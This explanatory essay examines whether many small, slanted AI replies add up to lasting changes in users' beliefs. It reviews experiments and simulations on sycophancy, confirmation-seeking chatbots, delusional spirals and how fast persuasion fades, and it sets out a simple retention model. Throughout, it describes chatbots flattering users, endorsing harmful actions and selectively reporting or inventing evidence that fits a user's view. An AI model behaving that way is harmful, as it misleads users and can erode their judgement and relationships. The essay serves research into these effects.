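# Measuring the cumulative influence of many small AI nudges on users' beliefs

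## Why single conversations cannot show a slow effect

Many people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for personal advice as well as for work, and researchers have started to study how these conversations affect users' beliefs and their relationships with other people. Most experiments so far cover a single conversation, but researchers who study cumulative influence want to know whether many slightly slanted answers, spread over weeks or months, change a person in ways that one answer would not.

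Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister over their father's care. Every few days she tells an assistant about the latest exchange, and each time it replies that her frustration makes sense and that she has a right to some distance. A reviewer reading any one of these replies would find little wrong with it. After three months and about thirty conversations, she no longer rings her sister. The replies may have contributed, or she may have decided to break off contact before she first opened the app and gone looking for agreement. Her sister may also have behaved so badly that distance is sensible, in which case the assistant's advice was decent throughout.

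A *nudge* is one AI response that slightly shifts a user's belief or feeling, whether or not anyone intended it. *Validation* is a response that affirms the user's view, feeling or action. The term is neutral, since people often deserve validation. *Sycophancy* is validation that the assistant gives whether or not the situation warrants it. One reply is rarely enough to detect sycophancy, because an honest assistant and a sycophantic one will both side with a user who is right.

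*Exposure*, or dose, is the amount and intensity of a given AI behaviour that a user has received. Thirty mild replies and three gushing ones are different exposures, and it is an open question which has the larger effect. The *cumulative effect* is the change caused by the whole history of exposure, beyond the lasting change from a single exposure.

### Telling cause from coincidence

A survey could find that heavy users of an assistant are lonelier than light users even if the assistant has no effect on loneliness, so this finding alone would not show that the assistant makes people lonely.

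*Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. Suppose 100 of 200 people have just gone through a breakup. Those 100 each score 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and the others each score 3, regardless of how much they use an AI assistant. Breakups also increase use of the assistant, so 80 of the 100 newly single people use it heavily, compared with 20 of the others. The heavy users then average 5.4 and the light users 3.6, a gap of 1.8 points that comes entirely from the breakups.

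In *reverse causation*, the outcome drives the exposure, and no third factor is needed. In another hypothetical group of 100 people, nobody has tried an assistant as of January, when fifty score 7 for loneliness and fifty score 3. In February, 40 of the lonelier people and 10 of the others start using one. A survey in March would show an average of 6.2 for users and 3.8 for non-users, although nobody's loneliness has changed since January.

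Random assignment deals with both problems. If coin tosses decide which of the first 200 people use the assistant, each group gets about half of the people with recent breakups, and both groups start at an average of about 4.5. If the assistant group later averages 5.0 while the other stays at 4.5, the difference comes from either the assistant or chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that size. Random assignment also balances factors nobody thought to measure. However, it protects only against confounding in what was randomly assigned. If participants receive an assistant at random but choose how often to talk to it, a comparison of frequent and infrequent users is open to confounding again.

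A real effect can be tiny, so researchers report an *effect size*. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

One example is an experiment on AI summaries of history, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either in its default framing or with a liberal or conservative slant induced by the researchers. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.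 Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summary averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.1. The standard deviation is roughly 0.7, so *d* is 0.14. If scores follow a bell curve and one reader is drawn at random from each group, the AI reader will hold the more liberal opinion about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The deliberately liberal summary had twice the effect (*d* = 0.28), and the conservative one had an effect about as large as the default's in the opposite direction (*d* = −0.13).

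Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This description is generous, because it rests only on the averages falling on either side of 3.5. When they split the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summary had no statistically significant effect in any of the three groups. The summary was still a nudge in the purest sense, because nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone and the facts were right.

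### What one conversation does

Validation has larger immediate effects, at least when researchers deliberately increase it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do, using three sets of prompts: 3,027 open-ended requests for advice; 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had ruled against the poster; and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

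The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's chart shows the gap in percentage points. On the open-ended requests, humans approved 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points higher, so the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans. The headline wording is easy to misread as a ratio, which would put the models' approval rate at only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also read the chart as percentage points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* kept the ambiguous wording, "48 percent more than humans did".

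The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results on the three collections, which measure slightly different things. The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero, but only because the researchers had picked posts that the community condemned. The 47 is just the rate at which the models endorsed the harmful actions. These figures are also hard to turn into a dose, because Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, which for the median model left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The 87% therefore applies only to answers that took a clear side and is not the share of all AI advice that flatters the user.

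They then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, improving the situation or changing their behaviour. The table gives the differences in ratings between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions, on scales from 1 to 7.

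| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply presented as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to these two outcomes. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply and 50% after the endorsing one. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but the researchers treated this analysis as exploratory.

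The effects shrink when the conflict is real. The published confidence intervals imply a *d* in the live chat of roughly 0.6 for the feeling of being right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. These are respectable numbers for one short conversation, but they come from a stark comparison. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, contains the instructions for the live chat. One version of the model treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. No group talked to a neutral model. Cheng and colleagues list this among their limitations, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies for approval. The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines any effect of approval with any opposite effect of disapproval,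 and the data cannot separate them. The woman with the sister gets mild sympathy every time, and a model that withheld it would hardly condemn her.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments on political attitudes that do have a proper control group, with 3,285 people in all. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to validate the participant's view in one group and to question it in another. A third group talked to the model without special instructions, and the control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment (1,019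 people) extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The changes were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Participants who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

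Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the model without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity. This version is the closest to what people use at home. It may still have an effect, because a sample of this size can miss a very small shift, and such a shift would be a concern if it recurred every few days. Given this result, the numbers for a deliberately sycophantic chatbot can't be assumed to apply to an ordinary one.

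In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the facts a chatbot supplied from the validation it gave. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If that holds outside politics, validation may change a belief little in any one conversation but still matter over time, because it brings the user back. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat likewise rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again. But both teams measured liking or intention after a single sitting, not how often people returned.

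### After the conversation ends

These studies collected ratings minutes after the exposure, so they don't show what participants thought the next morning. At the end of the live chat, the researchers told every participant which kind of model they had been given and explained that its stance was not a real judgement of their conduct. This was ethically right, but a follow-up survey a week later would have measured the effects of the chat and the correction together, making it hard to isolate any lasting effect of the chat.

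The same effect after one conversation can lead to very different effects after many. Say each conversation lowers the woman's view of her sister by 0.1 on a seven-point scale. If that effect wears off before the next conversation, her view will be 0.1 lower after the thirtieth conversation, just as it was after the first. If every effect lasts in full, her view will be 3 points lower, the distance from the middle of the scale to the bottom. The effect of each conversation could also grow as she comes to trust the assistant more, or shrink as she gets used to its sympathy. An experiment with one conversation can measure the 0.1 but can't show which of these will happen.

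Researchers also cannot calculate the long-run effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations. In the live chat, people who had talked to the critical model rated their own rightness at about 4.2, and people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated theirs about a point higher. Three increases of that size would push the average past 7, the top of the scale. The increases must therefore get smaller well before the thirtieth conversation, and researchers would have to measure when that happens.

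The claim that sycophancy compounds over time is therefore a conjecture, and Cheng and colleagues present it as one, discussing "potential mechanisms for compounding risks" as avenues for future research. Two of their mechanisms concern companies, which train models on users' immediate satisfaction and have little incentive to curb a trait that users like. These mechanisms would make models more sycophantic and so increase everyone's exposure, but they don't imply that the effects accumulate in any one person. The other two are more relevant to that question. Repeated use of AI may displace human relationships, and people who see the machine as objective may take its agreement for an outside opinion. The last mechanism has some single-session support, since the effects were stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

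Some evidence also suggests that repetition matters when people interact with AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves, across several kinds of task and algorithm. This is a reason to look for cumulative effects, but picking up a bias in a series of judgement tasks is very different from changing one's mind about a sister over a few months. Television researchers faced the same gap between brief and habitual exposure decades ago, and there is now a first three-week trial of sycophantic AI.

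### Checking answers one at a time

The gap in the research also appears in how companies and evaluators test AI systems. A typical safety test judges a single response to a single prompt. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that such tests can miss harm that comes from a sequence of interactions. In what they call trajectory neglect, assessors underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they focus on catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents.

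The three computer scientists, from Arizona State University, use an example much like the quarrel between the sisters. Someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. If this goes on for many sessions, the assistant may endorse one version of events again and again, and adapt its reassurance to whichever interpretations the user has welcomed before. Any harm would come from the direction of the whole exchange, as other explanations become harder for the user to consider. They compare this to social media, where a moderator can approve every post in a feed while the feed as a whole shows its reader only a narrow range of views.

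Finding no unacceptable response in a sample of outputs does not show that a system is safe for sustained use. Sampling longer conversations does not solve this by itself, because an evaluator who reads many turns but grades only the final answer still has not evaluated the sequence.

Li and colleagues also explain why such harm would be hard to detect. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a user's slow loss of willingness to consider other views leaves no such record. The cause is harder to identify too. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Evaluating people, unlike evaluating outputs, requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, all of which are open to dispute.

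This argument about what a given test can establish is sound, but it is not evidence that slow harm occurs. Li and colleagues offer no new data, call their example an illustration, and say that the comparison with social media identifies mechanisms to investigate. A sceptic might object that nobody can disprove a harm that is invisible in any single output. That would be fair if Li and colleagues had not made the claim testable by requiring anyone who alleges harm to specify an adverse outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI, with both the standard and the evidence open to challenge. A change in a user is not enough to show harm, because people ask for advice in order to change their minds or behaviour, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely.

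They also address the practical objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They answer that the evidence required should depend on what the product is for, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less evidence than a persistent personal adviser.

The woman no longer rings her sister, but this change alone does not show that the assistant harmed her. An evaluator would have to define a bad result beforehand, such as her coming to believe untrue things about her sister or losing a relationship she still wants. The evaluator would then have to show that people in her position fare better over the same three months with an assistant that sometimes asks how the other person sees the quarrel.

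## How small effects add up, fade or reinforce themselves

How far thirty sympathetic replies move the woman's view of her sister depends largely on how much of each reply's effect is left when the next one arrives. A one-line model makes this precise:

today's shift = retention × yesterday's shift + today's nudge

*Retention* is the share of an effect that survives from one day to the next, and the rest is decay. With a retention of 0.95, a person loses 5% of the accumulated shift every day. The model assumes constant retention and one nudge a day, always the same size and in the same direction. Real conversations break all of these assumptions, but the simple case shows what researchers would have to measure.

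Call the nudge *n* and the retention *r*. A person who starts from zero has shifted by n after the first day, by n + rn after the second and by n + rn + r²n after the third. After t days the terms sum to

shift after t days = n × (1 − rᵗ) / (1 − r)

Because r is below 1, rᵗ shrinks towards zero and the shift approaches a ceiling of n / (1 − r). At the ceiling, each day's decay cancels that day's nudge. If the nudges stop, the shift decays with a half-life of ln 0.5 / ln r days.

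Suppose an assistant shifts a belief by 0.01 standard deviations a day, a twentieth of a conventionally small effect.

| | Retention 0.95 | Retention 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 14 days | 69 days |
| Shift after 21 days of nudges | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Shift after 90 days of nudges | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Shift after 21 days of nudges, then 21 days without | 0.04 | 0.15 |

A three-week trial could barely distinguish a daily retention of 0.95 from one of 0.99. With a daily nudge of 0.01 standard deviations, the resulting shifts differ by 0.06 on day 21, and the margin of error is about 0.09 even with 1,000 people in each group. Researchers also don't know the size of the nudge in advance. A nudge of 0.007 with a retention of 0.99 produces the same shift of 0.13 on day 21 as a nudge of 0.01 with a retention of 0.95, but with continued exposure the first would approach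 0.70 and the second 0.20. Researchers can separate these cases with a *washout*, a period after exposure stops in which they measure how much of the effect remains. After 21 days without the assistant, 34% of the shift remains at a retention of 0.95 and 81% at 0.99, whatever the size of the nudge.

If the woman talks to her assistant every three days and each conversation lowers her opinion of her sister by 0.1 points, then after the thirtieth conversation her opinion is 0.7 points lower at a daily retention of 0.95 and 2 points lower at 0.99.

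### When nudges weaken, cross a threshold or feed on themselves

*Habituation* means that each nudge has less effect than the one before. If the daily nudge starts at 0.01 and shrinks by a tenth each day, then even with a retention of 0.99 the total shift peaks at about 0.08 in the fourth week and then declines, although the conversations continue.

Some evidence suggests that people habituate to news. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments in which a second partisan article added less than the first, or nothing. Their own experiment gave Americans short articles on legalising marijuana, a week apart, from Fox News, MSNBC or a neutral source. They found no reliable sign that two articles did more than one, but the test was close to uninformative, because the 95% confidence interval for two Fox articles ran from −4.62 to +5.92 times the effect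 of one. They calculate that a proper test would need at least 11,028 people, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

A *threshold* is a level of belief at which behaviour changes. The woman may think a little worse of her sister each week and still ring her, until one week she stops. Small average shifts matter most for people who were already close to the threshold. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve, and the 2.3% of people whose attitudes are at least two standard deviations below the initial average break off contact. If everyone's attitude worsens by 0.2 standard deviations, that share rises to 3.6%, and if it worsens by 1.0, the share rises to 16%. A threshold can also make the effect of a temporary shift permanent, because the sisters may stay estranged after the feeling that caused the break has faded.

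A shift in a user's beliefs may also change the nudges that follow. Once the woman thinks worse of her sister, she describes the next quarrel more harshly and asks a more leading question, which brings a more sympathetic answer. In 2007, the communication researcher Michael Slater proposed a similar theory about media, the *reinforcing spirals model*, in which people choose media that suit their views, those media strengthen the views, and the stronger views guide the next choice. Slater treats selection and influence as parts of one process, though researchers often treat them as rival explanations of the same correlation. Researchers can test for this process by questioning the same people repeatedly. Slater did not expect every spiral to run to an extreme, since friends and other sources usually moderate people's views.

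To include feedback in the equation, we can make each day's nudge grow by 0.04 for every unit of shift the person already has. The 0.04 adds to the retention, so for a person with a retention of 0.95, the shift accumulates as if the retention were 0.99 and approaches 1.0 instead of 0.20. If the retention and the feedback add up to 1 or more, the shift has no upper limit.

When the assistant is removed for the washout period, the feedback stops and the shift again keeps only 95% of its size each day. After 21 days of nudges and 21 days without them, a shift of about 0.06 would remain. A researcher with only the washout data would conclude that the effect fades fast and would badly underestimate how large it would become with continued use. A trial therefore needs several measurements during the exposure as well as after it.

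### A perfectly rational user and a flattering chatbot

Feedback can mislead even a user who reasons well. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tried to explain cases in which long conversations leave people certain of outlandish things. The Human Line Project, an advocacy group, has documented almost 300 such cases. The simulated user is a *Bayesian*, meaning that she holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the laws of probability when evidence comes in. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts by giving this a 50% probability. In the simulation, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

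1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these figures would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. In an impartial turn it picks at random and reports truthfully. In a sycophantic turn it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. A number π sets the share of sycophantic turns.
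4. The user revises her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each report of danger multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5, which is 3/5 divided by 2/5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood, a threshold at which someone might cancel a vaccination. If she starts at even odds, she reaches it once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1%, because reports of safety are more likely than reports of danger.

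They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals became more common as π rose, and were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users ended up certain of the falsehood. To check that the flattery mattered as well as the made-up evidence, they also simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random. It caused spirals too, but fewer at every level, since its errors did not follow the user's opinions.

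In this model, retention is 1, so the effects of nudges don't fade. The direction of each nudge also depends on the user's current belief. Small chance differences in the first few rounds therefore grow, and users who began with identical beliefs end up at opposite extremes.

The first remedy they tested forbids the chatbot to say anything false, but it can still choose which of its two true findings to mention. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two findings supports it 64% of the time, whereas a finding picked at random supports it 40% of the time. The restriction lowered the rate of spirals, but the rate still climbed with π and was significantly raised even at π = 0.1. Fact-checking an assistant's individual claims would not detect this selective reporting.

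The second remedy is to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter her. This informed user doesn't know how often it does, so she estimates π along with the safety of vaccines. The warning worked better than the first remedy. Spirals became much rarer at every level of π, and from π = 0.6 upwards they became rarer as π rose, because blatant flattery is easy to spot. Between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. With both remedies together, sycophancy still had a detectable effect from π = 0.2. A chatbot that flattered the informed user with selected facts misled her more often than one that lied, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect statistically. This matters for the slow effects considered here, since users find it harder to discount a mildly slanted assistant than a gushing one.

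### Growing surer without getting closer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related result with less machinery. A user has seen some evidence, d₀, and holds a probability p(h | d₀) for each hypothesis h. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, drawn from these probabilities. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, that fits this hypothesis, and she treats it as a fresh observation of the world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might mention and the examples she might get, her new belief is

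E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

which is exactly what she believed before. The reason is that the examples arrive with just the frequencies that her current beliefs lead her to expect, so on average they can't teach her anything.

Individual beliefs can change even when the group's average does not. If 100 users each give the true hypothesis a 30% chance, about 30 will mention it and about 70 will mention something else. After many agreeable examples, each user will be nearly certain of whatever they mentioned, but the average belief in the truth will still be 30%. A survey that tracked only the average would find no change, so researchers also need to measure how certain people are and how far apart their opinions are.

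Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the sequences were chosen at random from those that obeyed the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When the researchers told the chatbot to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% found it. When the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% did. Confidence fell by 56.8 points with random sequences, but rose by 9.5 with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the ordinary one.

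The result for the ordinary chatbot matters most, because nobody had told it to flatter users. It also fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that one-sided facts, more than validation, made political attitudes more extreme. But the comparison with random sequences favors the theory, since few people outside a laboratory get a random sample of the relevant evidence. When the researchers had the chatbot contradict each guess, 14.1% of participants found the rule, not significantly more than with the confirming chatbot. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, with nothing at stake. The experiment supports the first step of the mechanism but doesn't show whether misplaced confidence would last for days.

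### What simulated users can establish

A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that, in principle, users who are not gullible can spiral and a chatbot that never lies can mislead people in the long run, both of which could reasonably have been doubted before. They also changed one feature at a time, as simulations allow, to separate the effect of flattery from that of making things up.

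Chandra and colleagues chose their simulation's settings arbitrarily and report that other choices change the overall rate of spirals but not the ordering of the conditions. The simulated rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many people are at risk. They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist. That claim is too strong, because the simulated user has no other source of information, forgets nothing and sends a hundred messages on a single question. A real person may reason worse, but can also consult a doctor or lose interest.

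Other researchers use a language model to simulate the user. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes one such test, SpiralBench, in which a second model grades the chatbot's replies on nine criteria, including pushback and delusion reinforcement. This is a reasonable way to compare chatbots, since the replies come from real chatbots. But it can't show whether changes in belief last in people, because the simulated user has no experiences between sessions.

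Real conversations are a better source. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted a statistical model to logs in which users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. The model fitted far better when it let each side influence the other, with both influences decaying over time, than when it let only the user influence the chatbot. A reinforcing spiral would produce this pattern. But the logs come from people who had already developed delusions, and the chatbots' behaviour was not randomly assigned. The better fit means that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next, which could happen without the chatbot causing it.

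### How long persuasion lasts

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) estimated how fast the effects of political advertising on television fade. It used about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 American presidential campaign, conducted daily from 1 September to the election, and matched each one to the advertisements on air in that person's area. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those from the previous six weeks. The effect had a half-life of about four days, although estimates ranged from two to eleven depending on the curve the researchers fitted. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, the half-life was only one or two days.

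This is weaker evidence than an experiment because advertisers don't place advertisements at random. But the researchers tried to rule out other campaign activity, and they found no effect among people who never watched television news, which supports their result.

Their comparison of the two elections shows how much retention matters. They simulated a candidate who gets two viewings a day for six weeks against an opponent's one. In the smaller races, a single day's advantage added 2.5 percentage points on that day, and the full six weeks added 2.6 points on election day. In the presidential race, one day added only 0.5 points, but the six weeks added 2.9. Both six-week totals have standard errors above one point. Still, a weak effect that lasts can catch up with a strong one that fades almost overnight, because the strong one barely accumulates.

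Hill and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people form opinions. People who pay little attention answer a survey from whatever comes to mind, so a message affects their answers only while they remember it. Others weigh each message and keep a running tally, which lasts after they have forgotten the details. If they are right, a long conversation about one's own life might have a more lasting effect than television ads.

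Chatbot persuasion seems to last longer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o for about nine minutes, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments around elections in several countries, puts the share at roughly one-third.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The researchers questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months after a persuasive chat. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of the original. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also retested effects on charity donations after about four and a half months and could no longer detect any.

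The table converts these figures into the terms of the retention model, as if retention were constant.

| Exposure | Half-life | Ceiling for a daily nudge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, smaller races (Hill and colleagues) | 1–2 days | 0.02–0.03 |
| Advertisements, presidential race (Hill and colleagues) | 4 days | 0.06 |
| Chat, followed up after one month (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 20–24 days | 0.30–0.35 |
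| Chat, followed up after about ten months (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 107 days | 1.55 |

The two chatbot rows are hard to reconcile if effects decay at a constant rate. With a half-life of 24 days, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet 14% of the effect did. The studies used different models and issues, which may account for some of the gap. But the advertising effects followed the same pattern, decaying rapidly in the first days and then leaving about 5 to 10% after six weeks. Apparently most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

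That small remainder could dominate in the long run. Suppose nine-tenths of each 0.01 nudge fades quickly, with a daily retention of 0.8, and the last tenth fades slowly, with a retention of 0.995. After three weeks of daily use, the quick part contributes 0.045 to the shift and the slow part 0.02. After a year, the quick part still contributes 0.045, but the slow part contributes 0.17. A follow-up one week after a trial would mostly pick up the loss of the quick part and could easily miss the slow part, which makes up most of the shift after a year.

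Several trials have followed people for about two weeks and found that the effects fade little or not at all. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale and was 6.81 after 14 to 16 days. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up.

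The paper's abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks. The results make it plausible that the effects lasted that long, but the evidence that they grew is thin. Neither change between the end of the chat and the follow-up was statistically significant, and in the comparison for leniency, ratings of the neutral topics also fell by 0.17 over the same period, as much as the others did. Another problem is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate a second time. The neutral topics started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out.

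*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) has what looks like the clearest result. Among 400 participants, a conversation designed to make people more aware of the limits of their knowledge had an effect of 0.187 points both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. However, the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of about 0.09, so about half of the effect could have faded. The trial therefore only just excludes a daily retention of 0.95, the lower of the two in the worked example, which would leave 49% of the effect after 14 days.

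How long an effect lasts may also depend on the content. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that the effect of a chatbot that argued from moral duties partly faded within two weeks, while the effect of one that argued from consequences did not fade significantly. In nearly all of these trials the chatbot was trying to change someone's mind, usually with arguments, so they leave open whether the effect of mere validation lasts as long. A user's feeling of being in the right could wear off the same day, or it could last because the user keeps retelling the new version of the story.

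### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether effects this small deserve attention. In 1985 Robert Abelson calculated that a baseball player's batting skill explains about a third of one per cent of the variation in whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. Skill still matters over a season, because a player bats hundreds of times. David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued more generally in 2019 that an effect too small to matter on one occasion can have serious consequences over many. *Small Effects*, by Götz and colleagues (2022), draws on genetics to argue that complex psychological traits probably have very many causes, each with a small effect. A field that demands large effects will therefore reward inflated findings and overlook real ones.

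Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that this reasoning could serve as a "blanket justification" for any small effect. They argue that anyone who calls a small effect important should provide either evidence or a line of reasoning that could be shown to be wrong. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023) likewise warn in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* that psychologists risk accepting every effect as potentially important. They want researchers to consider the mechanisms that might counteract an effect as well as those that might amplify it.

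The baseball example supports the critics, at least for beliefs. A batter's hits add up because someone records them, so a run scored in April still counts in September even if the player hasn't changed. A nudge in April still matters in September only if some of its effect on the person's beliefs remains, or if it has already led to something lasting, such as an estrangement. Some outcomes of AI use do add up like runs, such as the number of apologies a person never makes. For those outcomes, it is fair to multiply a small effect by the number of occasions if the effect is the same each time. Doing the same for attitudes assumes a retention of 1, meaning that the effect never fades, and none of the evidence on political persuasion supports that.

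The argument from scale is similarly ambiguous. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations across a billion users may push many people over a threshold even if the effects of repeated nudges don't accumulate in any of them. That is a good reason to care about a small effect, but it applies to the population as a whole and doesn't assume that individuals are influenced gradually.

The retention model makes the claim of accumulation testable, as Primbs and colleagues ask. If an assistant shifts a belief by 0.01 a day with a retention of 0.99, the difference should be about 0.19 after three weeks of use and 0.15 after three more weeks without it. If a sufficiently precise trial found a difference near 0.04 after the break, the claim would be wrong.

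## What television research found, and why its findings were disputed

Nobody can randomly assign people to ten years of heavy or light television, so George Gerbner and Larry Gross, communication researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, compared people who already watched a lot with people who watched little. They called the method *cultivation analysis* because they thought television slowly cultivates a picture of the world in viewers. Researchers have used it since the 1970s, and it is the closest precedent for comparing heavy and light users of AI.

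The researchers first measured what television showed. Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Violence Profile No. 11*, drew on 1,674 programmes broadcast on American network television from 1967 to 1979. Coders noted every clear act or credible threat of physical violence, who committed it and who suffered it. In prime-time drama from 1969 to 1976, 64% of major characters committed or suffered violence. Official figures for the United States in 1970 put the rate at 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. When television and reality differ this much, researchers can ask people about reality and see whether their answers are closer to what television shows or to the official figures.

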